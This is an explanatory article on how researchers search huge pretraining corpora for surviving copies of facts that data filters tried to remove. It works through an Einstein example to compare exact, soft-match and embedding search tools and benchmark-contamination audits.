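# Searching pretraining corpora for copies of facts that were meant to be filtered out

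## What filtering removes, and what can remain

Developers make a large language model by training a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. The *pretraining corpus* is the text used in the first and longest stage of training, and most of a model's factual knowledge comes from it. Some of that text covers things the developers would rather keep out of the model, such as people's private details or laboratory methods that could help someone do harm. Developers can remove this text before training starts. A *filter* is the rule or program that decides what to remove, and a *withheld fact* is a fact that the developers tried to remove this way.

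Models trained on filtered corpora sometimes output the withheld facts anyway. The corpus may still contain a *residual copy*, which is a passage that got past the filter and states or conveys the fact, in any wording or language. The model may also have inferred the fact from other text in the corpus, or guessed it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers search the filtered corpus for residual copies. This is difficult partly because corpora are huge and partly because one fact can be expressed in many ways.

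### The corpus and the filter

Researchers measure corpora in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) converts to about 23.7 terabytes. Most text in such corpora comes from the web. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses the published Dolma 3 corpus from the same family of models, reports that it is 76% web crawl, about 14% scientific PDFs and 7% code, with the rest made up of mathematics, physics preprints and a little Wikipedia. English Wikipedia contributes 0.04%, so someone who finds nothing in the relevant Wikipedia article and stops there has left more than 99.9% of the corpus unsearched.

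Pretraining corpora are too large for people to read, so filters run automatically. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes automated filtering that detects personal data across the whole corpus and removes or redacts it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit alignment methods, divides filters into two kinds. Heuristic filters match keywords or block whole web domains. Model-based filters use a separate machine-learning model, usually a much smaller one, to score each text by its subject. Good labels are expensive at this scale, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out, which pushes developers toward cheap keyword lists and lightweight classifiers. These miss content that takes context to recognise.

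Most filters also keep or drop whole documents. For example, a travel guide to New Jersey might spend one sentence on Albert Einstein's last days. A classifier for biographies of physicists will correctly score the guide as travel writing and keep it, including that sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) scored individual tokens instead, so that the filter can hide a phrase and keep the page around it. This worked better than dropping documents in their tests on medical text. They acknowledge that their classifier targets tokens that carry knowledge of a subject, so it can miss text that builds a capability without stating any of that knowledge.

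### A fact is not a string

A computer stores text as strings, which are sequences of characters. Filters and searches work on strings, but the developers want to remove facts, and facts and strings don't correspond one to one.

The usual way to write down a fact independently of its wording is as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example (Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton). The triple is an abstraction, and the corpus contains only its *surface forms*, the particular words in which somebody expressed it. If developers tried to withhold this fact, it could survive in the following six ways.

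| Form | Example | What still matches "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Albert Einstein died in Princeton. | Everything |
| Reworded | Einstein passed away in Princeton. | The surname and the place |
| Pronoun or alias | The father of relativity died in Princeton. | The verb and the place |
| Another language | Альберт Эйнштейн умер в Принстоне. (Russian) | Nothing |
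| Split across sentences or documents | Einstein died on 18 April 1955. The hospital was the one in Princeton. | All the key words, but no sentence has them together |
| Implied by other facts | A pathologist at Princeton Hospital carried out Einstein's autopsy. | The surname and the place, with no statement of where he died |

These forms can combine. For example, a Russian memoir can refer to Einstein as "he" throughout. A fact can also be split across separate documents. One obituary gives the date of death but no place, and a history of Princeton Hospital mentions that its most famous patient died on that date. Neither document states the whole fact, but it can be inferred from the two together.

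It's unclear whether the implied form should count as a residual copy. Autopsies usually happen near the place of death, so the sentence about the pathologist is good evidence for Princeton, but a reader still has to infer that the death happened there. If a model makes the same inference, one researcher might say that the corpus conveyed the fact and another that the model derived it. There's no sharp line between the two, so it's worth deciding before a search begins how much inference a passage may require and still count as a copy. Otherwise, the answer to whether the model worked out the fact by itself will depend on an unrecorded choice.

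Filtering out a single fact can require searching for many pairs of surface forms. To delete facts from a Persian corpus, Oji and colleagues removed any sentence that contained both the subject and the object of a triple. (The appearance of both in one sentence or passage is a *co-occurrence*.) For the triple (Albert Einstein, field of work, physics), they needed two variants of Einstein's name and five of the Persian word for physics, which makes ten pairs. These pairs cover only Persian and don't include pronouns.

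*Position* holds that heuristic filters remove specific facts and historical events more easily than abstract ideas, and for some facts this is surely right. If the subject has a rare and distinctive name, developers can delete every document that contains the name, which solves most of the problem. Doing the same for Einstein would also delete much of the corpus's material on physics and twentieth-century history. A narrower rule, such as deleting documents that mention both Einstein and Princeton, removes less unrelated text and catches four of the six examples above. It misses the alias and the Russian sentence because a keyword list covers only the surface forms that its author thought of.

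### How many copies get through

Suppose 2,000 documents in the raw corpus state that Einstein died in Princeton and the filter catches 98% of them. Then

2,000 × (1 − 0.98) = 40

documents remain. The 2,000 is invented, but 98% is a realistic figure for a filter that its developers tuned to miss little: it is about the share of labelled target documents that the keyword stage caught in the biology filter that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built.

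The share that remains depends heavily on the filter's threshold, and a stricter threshold also removes more useful text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a classifier to find medical documents in a web corpus. At the threshold that best balanced missed documents against wrongly flagged ones, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in. At that rate, 300 copies of the Einstein fact would remain. For their experiments, they chose a much stricter threshold that caught 99% of the medical documents, which would reduce the 300 copies to 20, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were actually medical.

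A catch rate is also an average over documents, so it doesn't show which documents the filter misses, and that matters more for a search than the rate itself. Suppose 1,960 of the 2,000 documents are in English and 40 are in Russian. A filter that catches every English document and misses every Russian one scores 98%, as does a filter that misses 40 documents at random. The first is probably closer to how real filters behave, because they miss documents for specific reasons, such as unusual wording, an absent name, or a relevant sentence in a document about something else. Measured catch rates can hide this if the labelled documents are all alike. O'Brien and colleagues saw this problem in their own labelled documents, which came almost entirely from scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles.

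Filtering removes the copies of a fact that are easy to find. If a later search relies on the same cues as the filter, such as the same list of names, it will find nothing whether 40 copies remain or none.

Training pipelines can also add new copies after the filter has run. Olmo 3 has a second training stage, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of selected text. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 3 billion tokens from a synthetic dataset named "Wiki To RCQA" and 5.9 billion from "Reddit To Flashcards" in the recipe for this stage. Going by the names, these are question-and-answer sets that a language model wrote from Wikipedia and Reddit pages. Nothing suggests that withheld facts got into Olmo 3 this way. But a developer who filtered the pretraining corpus and then generated flashcards from unfiltered pages could reintroduce a withheld fact in reworded form, and a search of the pretraining corpus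 alone would miss it.

Forty documents among hundreds of millions might be plenty to teach the model where Einstein died, or too few, and counting them won't settle which. In a small experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of keeping Spanish out, and let varying shares of the Spanish stories past the filter. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few got through. Rathi and Radford recall a similar surprise with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its training documents were in English with an occasional French phrase, yet users could still get basic French out of it. They worry that larger models will need even fewer leaked samples. A language is very different from a single fact, though, because every Spanish sentence teaches some Spanish, while only the 40 documents teach where Einstein died. Models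 are also known to be poor at recalling facts about things that their training text seldom mentions.

### Three questions that people run together

When a filtered model answers "Princeton", it's tempting to ask only whether the filter failed. There are really three questions here:

1. Is there a residual copy in the corpus?
2. Did the model learn the fact from it?
3. Did this particular answer come from what the model learned there?

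A fact can be in the training corpus without being stored in the model, and a stored fact may not appear in the model's answers. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this with OLMo 2, an earlier model with a public corpus, by tracking facts from the training text through the model's internal activations to its answers. For rare facts that were in the corpus, a simple classifier applied to the activations scored 84%, while the model's own answers scored 54%. The model had apparently stored facts that its answers didn't reflect. The 84% somewhat overstates what was stored, since the same kind of classifier scored between 51% and 64% on events after the model's cutoff date, which the model couldn't have stored. Even so, the gap is large enough that a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact never got into the model.

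A right answer can also mislead, because the model may have reached it without a residual copy of the fact. Ye and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about those later events, after removing every question that any of the models had answered correctly without seeing the options. The largest model still picked the right option about 44% of the time. No document in the corpus could have reported the events, so these answers must have come from guesswork, elimination or general knowledge of how such events tend to go. Similarly, if a model's corpus places Einstein at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for his last two decades, Princeton is a good guess whether or not a residual copy exists.

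The third question is also harder to answer when the corpus contains many copies of a fact. A natural test of whether an answer came from a given document is to ask whether the answer would change if the document had been missing from training. With 40 copies, deleting any single one may change nothing, so each looks irrelevant on its own, even if deleting all 40 would leave the model unable to answer.

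The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If copies leaked through, the developers need a better filter. If the model inferred that Einstein died in Princeton from his employer and home address, even a perfect filter for statements about his death would have made no difference, and the developers have to decide whether to withhold the employer and address too. The explanation also matters to anyone who wants to credit a model with a discovery, because the claim that the model worked something out by itself is much less interesting if a forum post in the corpus already contained the answer.

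Searching the text helps answer only the first question. Finding a residual copy settles that question, since anyone can read the passage. A search that finds none is a *negative result*, and how strongly it suggests that no copies remain depends on *search recall*, the share of the residual copies present that the search finds. A search that finds 10 of the 40 Einstein documents has a recall of 25%. In real cases nobody knows how many copies remain, so recall has to be estimated indirectly. Without an estimate, a negative result is compatible with almost any number of residual copies. Testing the model, by asking it questions or by retraining it without certain passages, helps answer the second and third questions. It can't replace the search, because a model may have learned a fact that it fails to output, or output one that was not in its training data.

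Searching for the exact original wording takes the least compute of any search, but it finds only one of the six Einstein sentences.

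## Searching by string: exact and word-by-word approximate matches

The simplest way to search a corpus is to read it from start to finish and compare the query with the text at every position. grep, a standard program for finding text in files, works this way and is fast enough for a few gigabytes. But at a gigabyte per second, one pass over the 23.7 terabytes of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would take more than six hours, and checking for a single fact can take dozens of queries. Search engines for pretraining corpora therefore read the text once, build an index, and answer every later query from it.

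Most string searches look for an *exact match*, where the corpus contains the query string character for character or token for token. A few also accept a *soft match*, where the word order stays the same but some words are replaced by others with similar meanings, or a word is added or missing.

### Counting a phrase with a suffix array

Take the sentence "Einstein lived in Princeton and died in Princeton" and number its words from 1 to 8. A *suffix* is everything from one word to the end of the text, so this sentence has eight suffixes. Here they are in alphabetical order, ignoring capitals:

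| Row | Starts at word | Suffix | Word just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | and died in Princeton | Princeton |
| 2 | 6 | died in Princeton | and |
| 3 | 1 | Einstein lived in Princeton and died in Princeton | (none) |
| 4 | 7 | in Princeton | died |
| 5 | 3 | in Princeton and died in Princeton | lived |
| 6 | 2 | lived in Princeton and died in Princeton | Einstein |
| 7 | 8 | Princeton | in |
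| 8 | 4 | Princeton and died in Princeton | in |

The *suffix array* is the second column: 5, 6, 1, 7, 3, 2, 8, 4. The computer doesn't store the suffixes, because it can read them from the text starting at those positions.

Wherever a phrase occurs, some suffix begins with it, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The suffixes that begin with "in Princeton" are therefore together, in rows 4 and 5. To count them, the computer finds the first and last of these rows by binary search. It checks row 4, near the middle, and finds the phrase there, so the first match must be in row 4 or earlier. It then checks row 2 ("died") and row 3 ("Einstein"), which both come before "in Princeton" alphabetically, so row 4 is the first match. A similar search finds that row 5 is the last, and the count is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. Each check halves the rows that remain, so eight rows take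 three checks and a trillion rows take about forty.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine of the same name built on this structure. Its index uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for a suffix-array entry. The index for RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, fills about 10 terabytes and took two days to build on one large machine. Counting a phrase's occurrences takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase has two tokens or a thousand. The block of matching rows also gives the position of every occurrence, so the engine can fetch the documents that contain the phrase.

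Infini-gram can also search for several phrases near each other, which is useful because a fact links two entities and the words between them vary. "Einstein AND Princeton" returns passages with both names, and OR lets the searcher list alternative spellings of either one. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, the public service allows at most 100 tokens between the phrases by default, and a user can raise this to 1,000, so a biography that names Einstein in its first paragraph and Princeton ten pages later won't match.

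The service also takes a shortcut with common words. If more than 50,000 matches exist for one of the phrases, it checks a random 50,000 documents and estimates the total from those. Suppose that five million documents mention Einstein and that 40 of them name Princeton nearby. The sample covers 1% of the documents, and the chance that it includes none of the 40 is

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

so two times out of three the engine would report zero. (The documentation warns about this, with "birds AND oil" as its example.) The reply does mark such counts as approximate. Someone who runs the engine on their own machine can raise the limits as far as the hardware allows, according to infini-gram's *Python Package* page.

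*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made the index much smaller by replacing the suffix array with an *FM-index*, a compressed relative that biologists use to search DNA. The last column of the table above illustrates it by listing the word just before each suffix (the real index uses single bytes). Suffixes that begin alike often follow the same word, so equal entries bunch together, as "in" does in rows 7 and 8, and compress well. The column also makes it possible to search for a phrase from its last word backwards. To count "died in Princeton", a search starts with "Princeton", which begins the suffixes in rows 7 and 8. The word before it is "in" both times, so "in Princeton" occurs twice, in rows 4 and 5. The words before those two are "died" and "lived", so "died in Princeton" occurs once.

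The finished index is 0.44 times the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text this way in 50 days on a single machine. The compression makes some operations slow. The engine takes about 4.5 seconds to display a 3,000-character document from the largest corpus, because it has to rebuild the text piece by piece. Searching for two names near each other is impractical, because the engine would first have to convert every match for each name back into a position in the text. Infini-gram mini is therefore good for searching a large amount of text for a long, distinctive string, while infini-gram is better for finding pairs such as Einstein and Princeton.

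### What a zero guarantees

If one of these engines returns zero for a plain phrase, the guarantee is that this string does not occur in this indexed text.

The indexed text may differ from what the model trained on. Infini-gram offers an index of the OLMo 2 pretraining mix, with 4,575 billion tokens, and another for the finished 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with 4,611 billion. The extra tokens presumably come from later training stages, and a search of the smaller index misses them. Most of the indexes listed on infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page are raw web crawls, the latest from July 2025. A hit in one of those shows that the fact was on the web, but it is only weak evidence that the fact got past a particular developer's filter.

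The guarantee also covers only the exact string, and many small differences can defeat it:

- Both engines distinguish capitals, so a headline that reads "ALBERT EINSTEIN DIED IN PRINCETON" doesn't match.
- Punctuation counts. "Albert Einstein died, in Princeton, at the age of 76" has a comma that the query lacks.
- Infini-gram matches whole tokens, and a word directly after a quotation mark can be a different token from the same word after a space. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, note that searches miss words for this reason. Infini-gram mini avoids the problem because it indexes bytes.
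- Scanned pages contain errors such as "Prlnceton", and words that a line break has cut in two. Older scientific PDFs are often scans.
- Any rewording defeats the search, even a single synonym.

An experiment by Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, gives an idea of how often the trivial differences matter. They had a language model write 400 short English phrases on a wide range of subjects and searched for each in FineWeb-Edu, a 1.4-trillion-token corpus of educational web pages. Infini-gram found nothing for 12.3% of the phrases, while an exact search that ignored capitals and token boundaries found nothing for 5.8%. The corpus therefore contained more than half of the phrases that infini-gram missed.

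A searcher can handle capitals by listing both spellings with OR, but stray characters in the middle of a sentence are harder. *WinoWhat* (2025), which checked whether test sentences had leaked into two public corpora, found the longest run of tokens from each sentence that occurred anywhere in the corpus, took 100 tokens of text around every occurrence, and asked a language model whether the full sentence was there. This method works even when a formatting code interrupts the sentence. But the paper skipped any sentence whose longest run occurred more than 100 times, which could easily exclude a short statement about a famous person.

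To find reworded text, Ruckdeschel and colleagues used a language model to expand each query. Their program extracts the query's key phrases, has the model propose about five synonyms for each and ten associated terms, and looks for all of them in an infini-gram index. In a test on 301 queries with known relevant documents, searching for the original key phrases found 69.6% of those documents on average, and searching for the expanded set found 85.0%. On the hardest tenth of the queries, recall rose from 16% to 45%.

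These figures are measured search recall, but finding the relevant documents among the results would take a lot of reading. The expanded queries returned 3.8 million documents on average, of which about 228 were relevant. After the program cut these to a ranked list of 1,000, the list held only 39% of the relevant documents. A document counted as relevant if it was useful for the query as a whole, and such a document is probably easier to find than a page that states one particular fact.

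### Overlap rules from contamination audits

Much of the practical experience with searching corpora comes from *decontamination*, the removal of training text that overlaps with test questions. Developers test models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions, and a score means little if the questions were in the training text. Most rules for what counts as an overlap use *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens.

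*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that GPT-3's developers counted a shared 13-gram as contamination, and GPT-4's developers counted a shared 50-character string. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) lists several rules that measure how much of a question matches. Google's PaLM team computed the share of a question's n-grams that occur in the corpus. Meta's Llama 2 team let a match include a few differing tokens, with the number capped by a fixed "skip budget". A later variant of the Llama 2 rule considers only the longest matching stretch.

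A rule with a smaller n can tolerate more rewording. A 25-word sentence contains 13 different 13-grams, all of which include the thirteenth word, so changing that one word leaves no 13-gram intact. The same sentence contains 18 different 8-grams, and ten of these don't include the thirteenth word, so an 8-gram rule would still catch the copy. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) tested n values of 8, 10, 13 and 20 on real benchmarks and found that values above 8 nearly always missed questions whose presence in the corpus had apparently raised a model's score.

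A small n produces more coincidental matches, since short runs of ordinary words recur in many unrelated texts. The decontamination tool in *Olmo 3* reduces these matches by giving rare n-grams more weight than common ones and by requiring a closer match when the text is short.

Withheld facts can be too short for any of these rules. "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" has five words and 33 characters, so it contains no 13-gram, no 8-gram and no 50-character string. A search for it has to match on four or five words, where coincidental matches are common and one synonym is enough to miss a copy. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out that a sensible n depends on the length of the test text, and that two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing any n-gram, so no choice of n solves the problem completely.

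Rules that delete whole documents have a related weakness. Before evaluating infini-gram, Liu and colleagues cleaned their corpora by removing a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occurred in the evaluation texts. This is a reasonable way to catch copied documents, but it keeps a long web page that quotes one test passage, for the same reason that the New Jersey travel guide got past the filter.

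Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini for one of the largest audits of this kind. They cut each test question into 50-character strings, starting a new one at every word, and computed

η = (strings that occur in the corpus) ÷ (all strings from the question)

They labelled a question clean if η was below 20%, dirty if it was 80% or more, and suspicious in between. They applied this to 24 benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte corpus of selected web text, these were some of the shares of dirty items:

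| Benchmark | What it tests | Dirty items |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 40.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 32.6% |
| MMLU | Many school and university subjects | 27.7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0% |

The audit also showed leaks appearing over time. AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, was clean in DCLM-baseline, whose text ends in 2022, but three of the problems were dirty in a web crawl from January 2025. All of these percentages are probably underestimates, because the search was exact and case-sensitive.

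Xu and colleagues then retrieved the matching documents and had a language model sort them. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared together with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. Another 10.9% appeared without the answer, and this share rose to 30.2% in the January 2025 crawl. A few matched by coincidence. For example, the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" turned up in an unrelated piece of dialogue. A person or program also has to read the hits in a search for withheld facts, because a quiz page that asks where Einstein died but gives no answer would match the question without being a residual copy.

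### MinHash and BM25

The methods so far look for a particular string inside a document. MinHash and BM25 are two widely used methods that score a document as a whole.

MinHash finds near-duplicates by estimating the overlap between documents. The overlap between two documents is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing the full sets of n-grams for every pair of documents would take too long, so MinHash feeds every n-gram to a *hash function*, which turns text into an arbitrary but repeatable number, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their overlap. If 100 different hash functions are used and the smallest numbers match for 80 of them, the overlap is about 80%.

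Measuring 3-gram overlap between documents is useful after somebody has found a residual copy. If the copy is in an obituary, for example, the method can find other websites that reprinted the obituary with small edits. It's a poor way to find the first copy, because one sentence contributes very little to the overlap with a long document. "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" contains three 3-grams. If a travel guide with 2,000 different 3-grams includes the sentence word for word, the overlap is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%, which is far too small to notice.

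BM25 is a formula that many ordinary search engines use to rank results. It scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the last. The formula lowers the scores of long documents because they contain more words of every kind. BM25 ignores word order, so for the query "Einstein died in Princeton", a sentence stating that fact scores about the same as one in which Einstein hears in Princeton that a friend has died. Almost any query returns a ranked list, even if the corpus has no copy of the fact, so the searcher has to decide how far down to read before concluding that there isn't one.

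### Soft matching with word vectors

The tool agrep loosens string search by tolerating a few wrong characters, and would match "Prlnceton" with "Princeton". It has no index, so it reads the entire text for every query. It also measures only differences in spelling. *SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "person" and "people", closely related words that such a tool will probably fail to match.

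Their own program compares meanings, one word at a time. It uses *word vectors*, which are lists of numbers computed so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For each word of the query, the program collects all words in its vocabulary that are above a chosen similarity. It then searches the corpus for words from these collections in the order of the query. Because it compares vectors only within the vocabulary, which is tiny compared with the corpus, it can search a few billion words in less than a second.

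A word-by-word approximate search for "Theorem 1" also finds "Lemma 5". This flexibility is useful to linguists but less useful for checking facts, because a search for "John was born in" also returns "Edward had died in". Opposites such as "born" and "died" have similar word vectors because people use them in similar sentences.

When Yoneda and colleagues tested SoftMatcha, it couldn't handle more than 50 billion tokens, less than 1% of the corpus used to train Olmo 3. SoftMatcha 2, by an overlapping team, replaces the original's index with a suffix array. The new difficulty is that a suffix array looks up only one string at a time. If each word of a five-word query has ten acceptable substitutes, there are 100,000 strings to look up, and every further word multiplies the number by ten.

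SoftMatcha 2 keeps the number down by building the strings word by word and discarding those that don't occur in the corpus. Yoneda and colleagues explain this with the query "olympics gold medal":

1. The program lists everything in its dictionary that is similar enough to "olympics", such as "olympic" or "paralympics", and drops whatever the corpus doesn't contain.
2. It extends each survivor so that the result is still similar enough to "olympics gold". This gives strings like "olympic silver". It looks these up and again drops the ones that don't occur.
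3. It extends the remaining strings in the same way to match all of "olympics gold medal".

If the first two words of a candidate never appear together in the corpus, the program skips all of their continuations. A typical five-word query had more than 10,000 possible strings that were similar enough to match, of which about 29 appeared in a sample corpus of 8.6 billion tokens. Skipping these candidates and using an index that needs only one disk access per lookup allowed 95% of searches over 1.4 trillion tokens to finish within 0.28 seconds. The index, including the text, takes up 21.6 terabytes and accepts queries of up to 12 tokens.

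The program also needs a single score for how well a whole phrase matches. The original SoftMatcha took the lowest similarity among the words. This ignores all the other words: for the query "silver medal", the phrases "gold medal" and "gold medals" get the same score, although the second differs in two places. Adding up all the differences goes wrong in another way, by favouring phrases that match exactly except for one completely unrelated word. SoftMatcha 2 uses a *smooth minimum*, which depends mostly on the worst word but still takes some account of the others. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the similarities of the word pairs, then

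similarity = 1 − log_β [ 1 + (β^(1 − c₁) − 1) + (β^(1 − c₂) − 1) + … ]

with β = 10,000. Yoneda and colleagues give the example of "gold medal" against "bronze medals". "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, while "medal" and its plural reach 0.85. The two terms are

10,000^(1 − 0.63) − 1 ≈ 29.2

10,000^(1 − 0.85) − 1 ≈ 3.0

and the result is 1 − log₁₀₀₀₀(1 + 29.2 + 3.0) ≈ 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. This is just below the plain minimum of 0.63, because the plural costs a little. If both words had matched equally badly, at 0.63, the score would have been about 0.56.

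For an extra or missing word, the program multiplies the score by a factor below 1, which is close to 1 for words that carry little information, such as "the". In FineWeb-Edu, "importance of the machine learning" occurs 103 times. The more natural phrase without "the" occurs 12,662 times and gets a score of 85%, but an exact search for the first phrase would have missed all of those occurrences.

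A passage can score high without stating the same fact. For the query "paris to beijing", "paris to shanghai" scores 65% and "brussels to beijing" 59%. A search for "Einstein died in Princeton" would presumably also return strings that name other physicists or other university towns. The program shows only the 20 best strings by default, so these strings could keep a real rewording off the list.

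### What soft matching adds in practice

Yoneda and colleagues repeated the contamination audit with soft matching on seven of the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues had used. They took every 10-token string from each question and counted it as matched if anything in FineWeb-Edu scored at least 0.6 against it. They classed a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its strings matched. Exact matching had flagged 338 of the 2,564 questions, and soft matching flagged 36 more. They read all 36 and judged 29 to be truly contaminated.

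The 29 include 11 cases of "template leakage", in which the corpus has the same problem with different numbers. This is a fair concern for a mathematics test, since a model can learn the method. In a search for a withheld fact, it would be a false alarm, because a sentence with a different date or place states a different fact. The corpus contained the other 18 questions in altered form. Most differ by a comma or a small word such as "in" or "a". One has "risk" in place of "likelihood", but such substitutions are rare.

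Soft matching found about 5% more copies than exact matching, and nearly all of them were almost verbatim. Thoroughly reworded copies of test questions may be rare, but I think it's more likely that the rule can't find them, because 80% of the strings have to match nearly word for word.

In a second test, Yoneda and colleagues drew 400 sentences of 20 to 50 words from 10,000 documents, had a language model reword each one, and checked whether each search method ranked the source document first. SoftMatcha 2, infini-gram and the original SoftMatcha searched for every four-word string in the reworded sentence, while BM25 searched for its individual words.

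| Method | Source document ranked first |
|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 65.5% |
| SoftMatcha | 74.5% |
| BM25 | 82.8% |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 84.3% |

Soft matching clearly beats exact matching here, but its lead over BM25 is only six sentences out of 400. The infini-gram result is surprisingly good for a method that needs four identical words in a row. Long sentences contain names, figures and fixed expressions that a careful paraphrase keeps, and any of these can identify the source among only 10,000 documents. The Einstein sentence contains only two four-word strings, and a pretraining corpus has hundreds of millions of documents or more, so search recall for a short withheld fact could be much lower than 84%.

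Yoneda and colleagues also note that the program compares single words, so it can't match a word with a phrase that replaces it, such as "U.S." with "United States". Many aliases and everyday paraphrases involve this kind of replacement.

### The six Einstein sentences

The table below compares three searches on the six forms in which the fact about Einstein's death could survive. The first two columns search for "Albert Einstein died in Princeton", and the third uses infini-gram's AND with its default distance of 100 tokens. The soft-match column is a prediction based on how the program works.

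| Form | Exact match | Soft match | Einstein AND Princeton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Found | Found | Found |
| Reworded ("passed away") | Missed | Uncertain | Found |
| Alias ("the father of relativity") | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Russian | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Split across two sentences | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Implied by the autopsy | Missed | Missed | Found |

The search may not find the reworded sentence because it drops "Albert", replaces "died" with "passed" and adds "away", and each change lowers the score. Leaving "Albert" out of the query would make a match more likely. To find the Russian sentence, the searcher would need a Russian query and Russian word vectors. Soft matching would then help with the many endings of Russian nouns, though not always by much. In a Russian test corpus, the plural of "gold medal" scored 45.2% against the singular, just above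 the program's usual cutoff of 45%.

The AND query does best because it ignores everything between the two names. It fails if the two halves of the fact are in separate documents. It also returns every page about Einstein's two decades at the Institute for Advanced Study, and someone has to sort through those.

A shorter exact query, "died in Princeton", matches the sentence that calls Einstein the father of relativity, but also sentences about other people who died there. Together with the AND query, it finds five of the six forms, and a Russian query would find the last. But it's easy to choose the right queries when you can see all six sentences. In a real search nobody has that list, and a string search can only find wordings that the searcher has thought of or that a synonym program has suggested.

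## Searching by meaning: embeddings and a language-model judge

An embedding search compares passages by meaning, so nobody has to guess a copy's wording in advance. An *embedding* is like a word vector for a whole passage, a list of usually several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Developers train a neural network, called an *encoder*, to compute similar embeddings for passages with similar meanings. "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" and "Einstein passed away in Princeton" should therefore get nearly the same numbers.

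### How the search works

1. The searcher cuts the corpus into chunks, usually between a paragraph and a few pages long.
2. The encoder turns every chunk into an embedding. This is the slow step, but it only has to happen once.
3. The same encoder turns the query, such as "Albert Einstein died in Princeton", into an embedding.
4. The computer calculates the cosine similarity between the query and every chunk, and sorts the chunks from most to least similar.
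5. A language model, the *judge*, reads the query alongside each of the top matches and decides whether the chunk really states the fact.

The judge is necessary because a high similarity often means only that two passages share a subject. A page about Einstein's house in Princeton will be close to the query whether or not it mentions his death. The search still needs the ranking because running a language model over trillions of tokens for every query would cost far too much.

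The judge is much more accurate than the encoder, which has to summarise a chunk without access to the question. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 46 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. Given everything at once, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly. The best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results. The judge will probably identify a residual copy if it receives one, so the bigger risk is that the copy ranks too low to reach the judge.

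### A search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues used this procedure in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) to look for *semantic duplicates* of test questions, which are training passages with the same content but different wording. Yang, Chiang and colleagues had already found such duplicates in training corpora in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They also showed that standard decontamination misses these duplicates and that training on them raises a model's scores. Their search covered only 23 gigabytes of text, compared with about 260 in the 2026 search.

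Those 260 gigabytes include all of Olmo 3's post-training data (the comparatively small datasets that turn a pretrained model into an assistant) but only a random 1% of the pretraining and midtraining text, because the team couldn't afford to embed the rest. Embedding the 260 gigabytes took about two days on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, the full 23.7 terabytes of the pretraining corpus would take the same GPUs about six months, which is a small job for a company that trains large models.

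The queries came from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners), CodeForces (programming competition problems), MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). For each programming problem, the search ranked roughly 350 million chunks. Gemini 3 Flash then judged up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs Flash flagged.

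Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. MuSR had none, and no chunk had a similarity above about 0.4 to any MuSR mystery.

The CodeForces result depended heavily on how many of each problem's matches the judge read. The top match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems, but 75.9% had a duplicate somewhere in their top 100. Spiesberger and colleagues expect that reading further would find more. The similarity score doesn't provide an obvious cutoff. Fewer than 1% of the pairs scoring below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and above 0.8 it was still only 60–85%.

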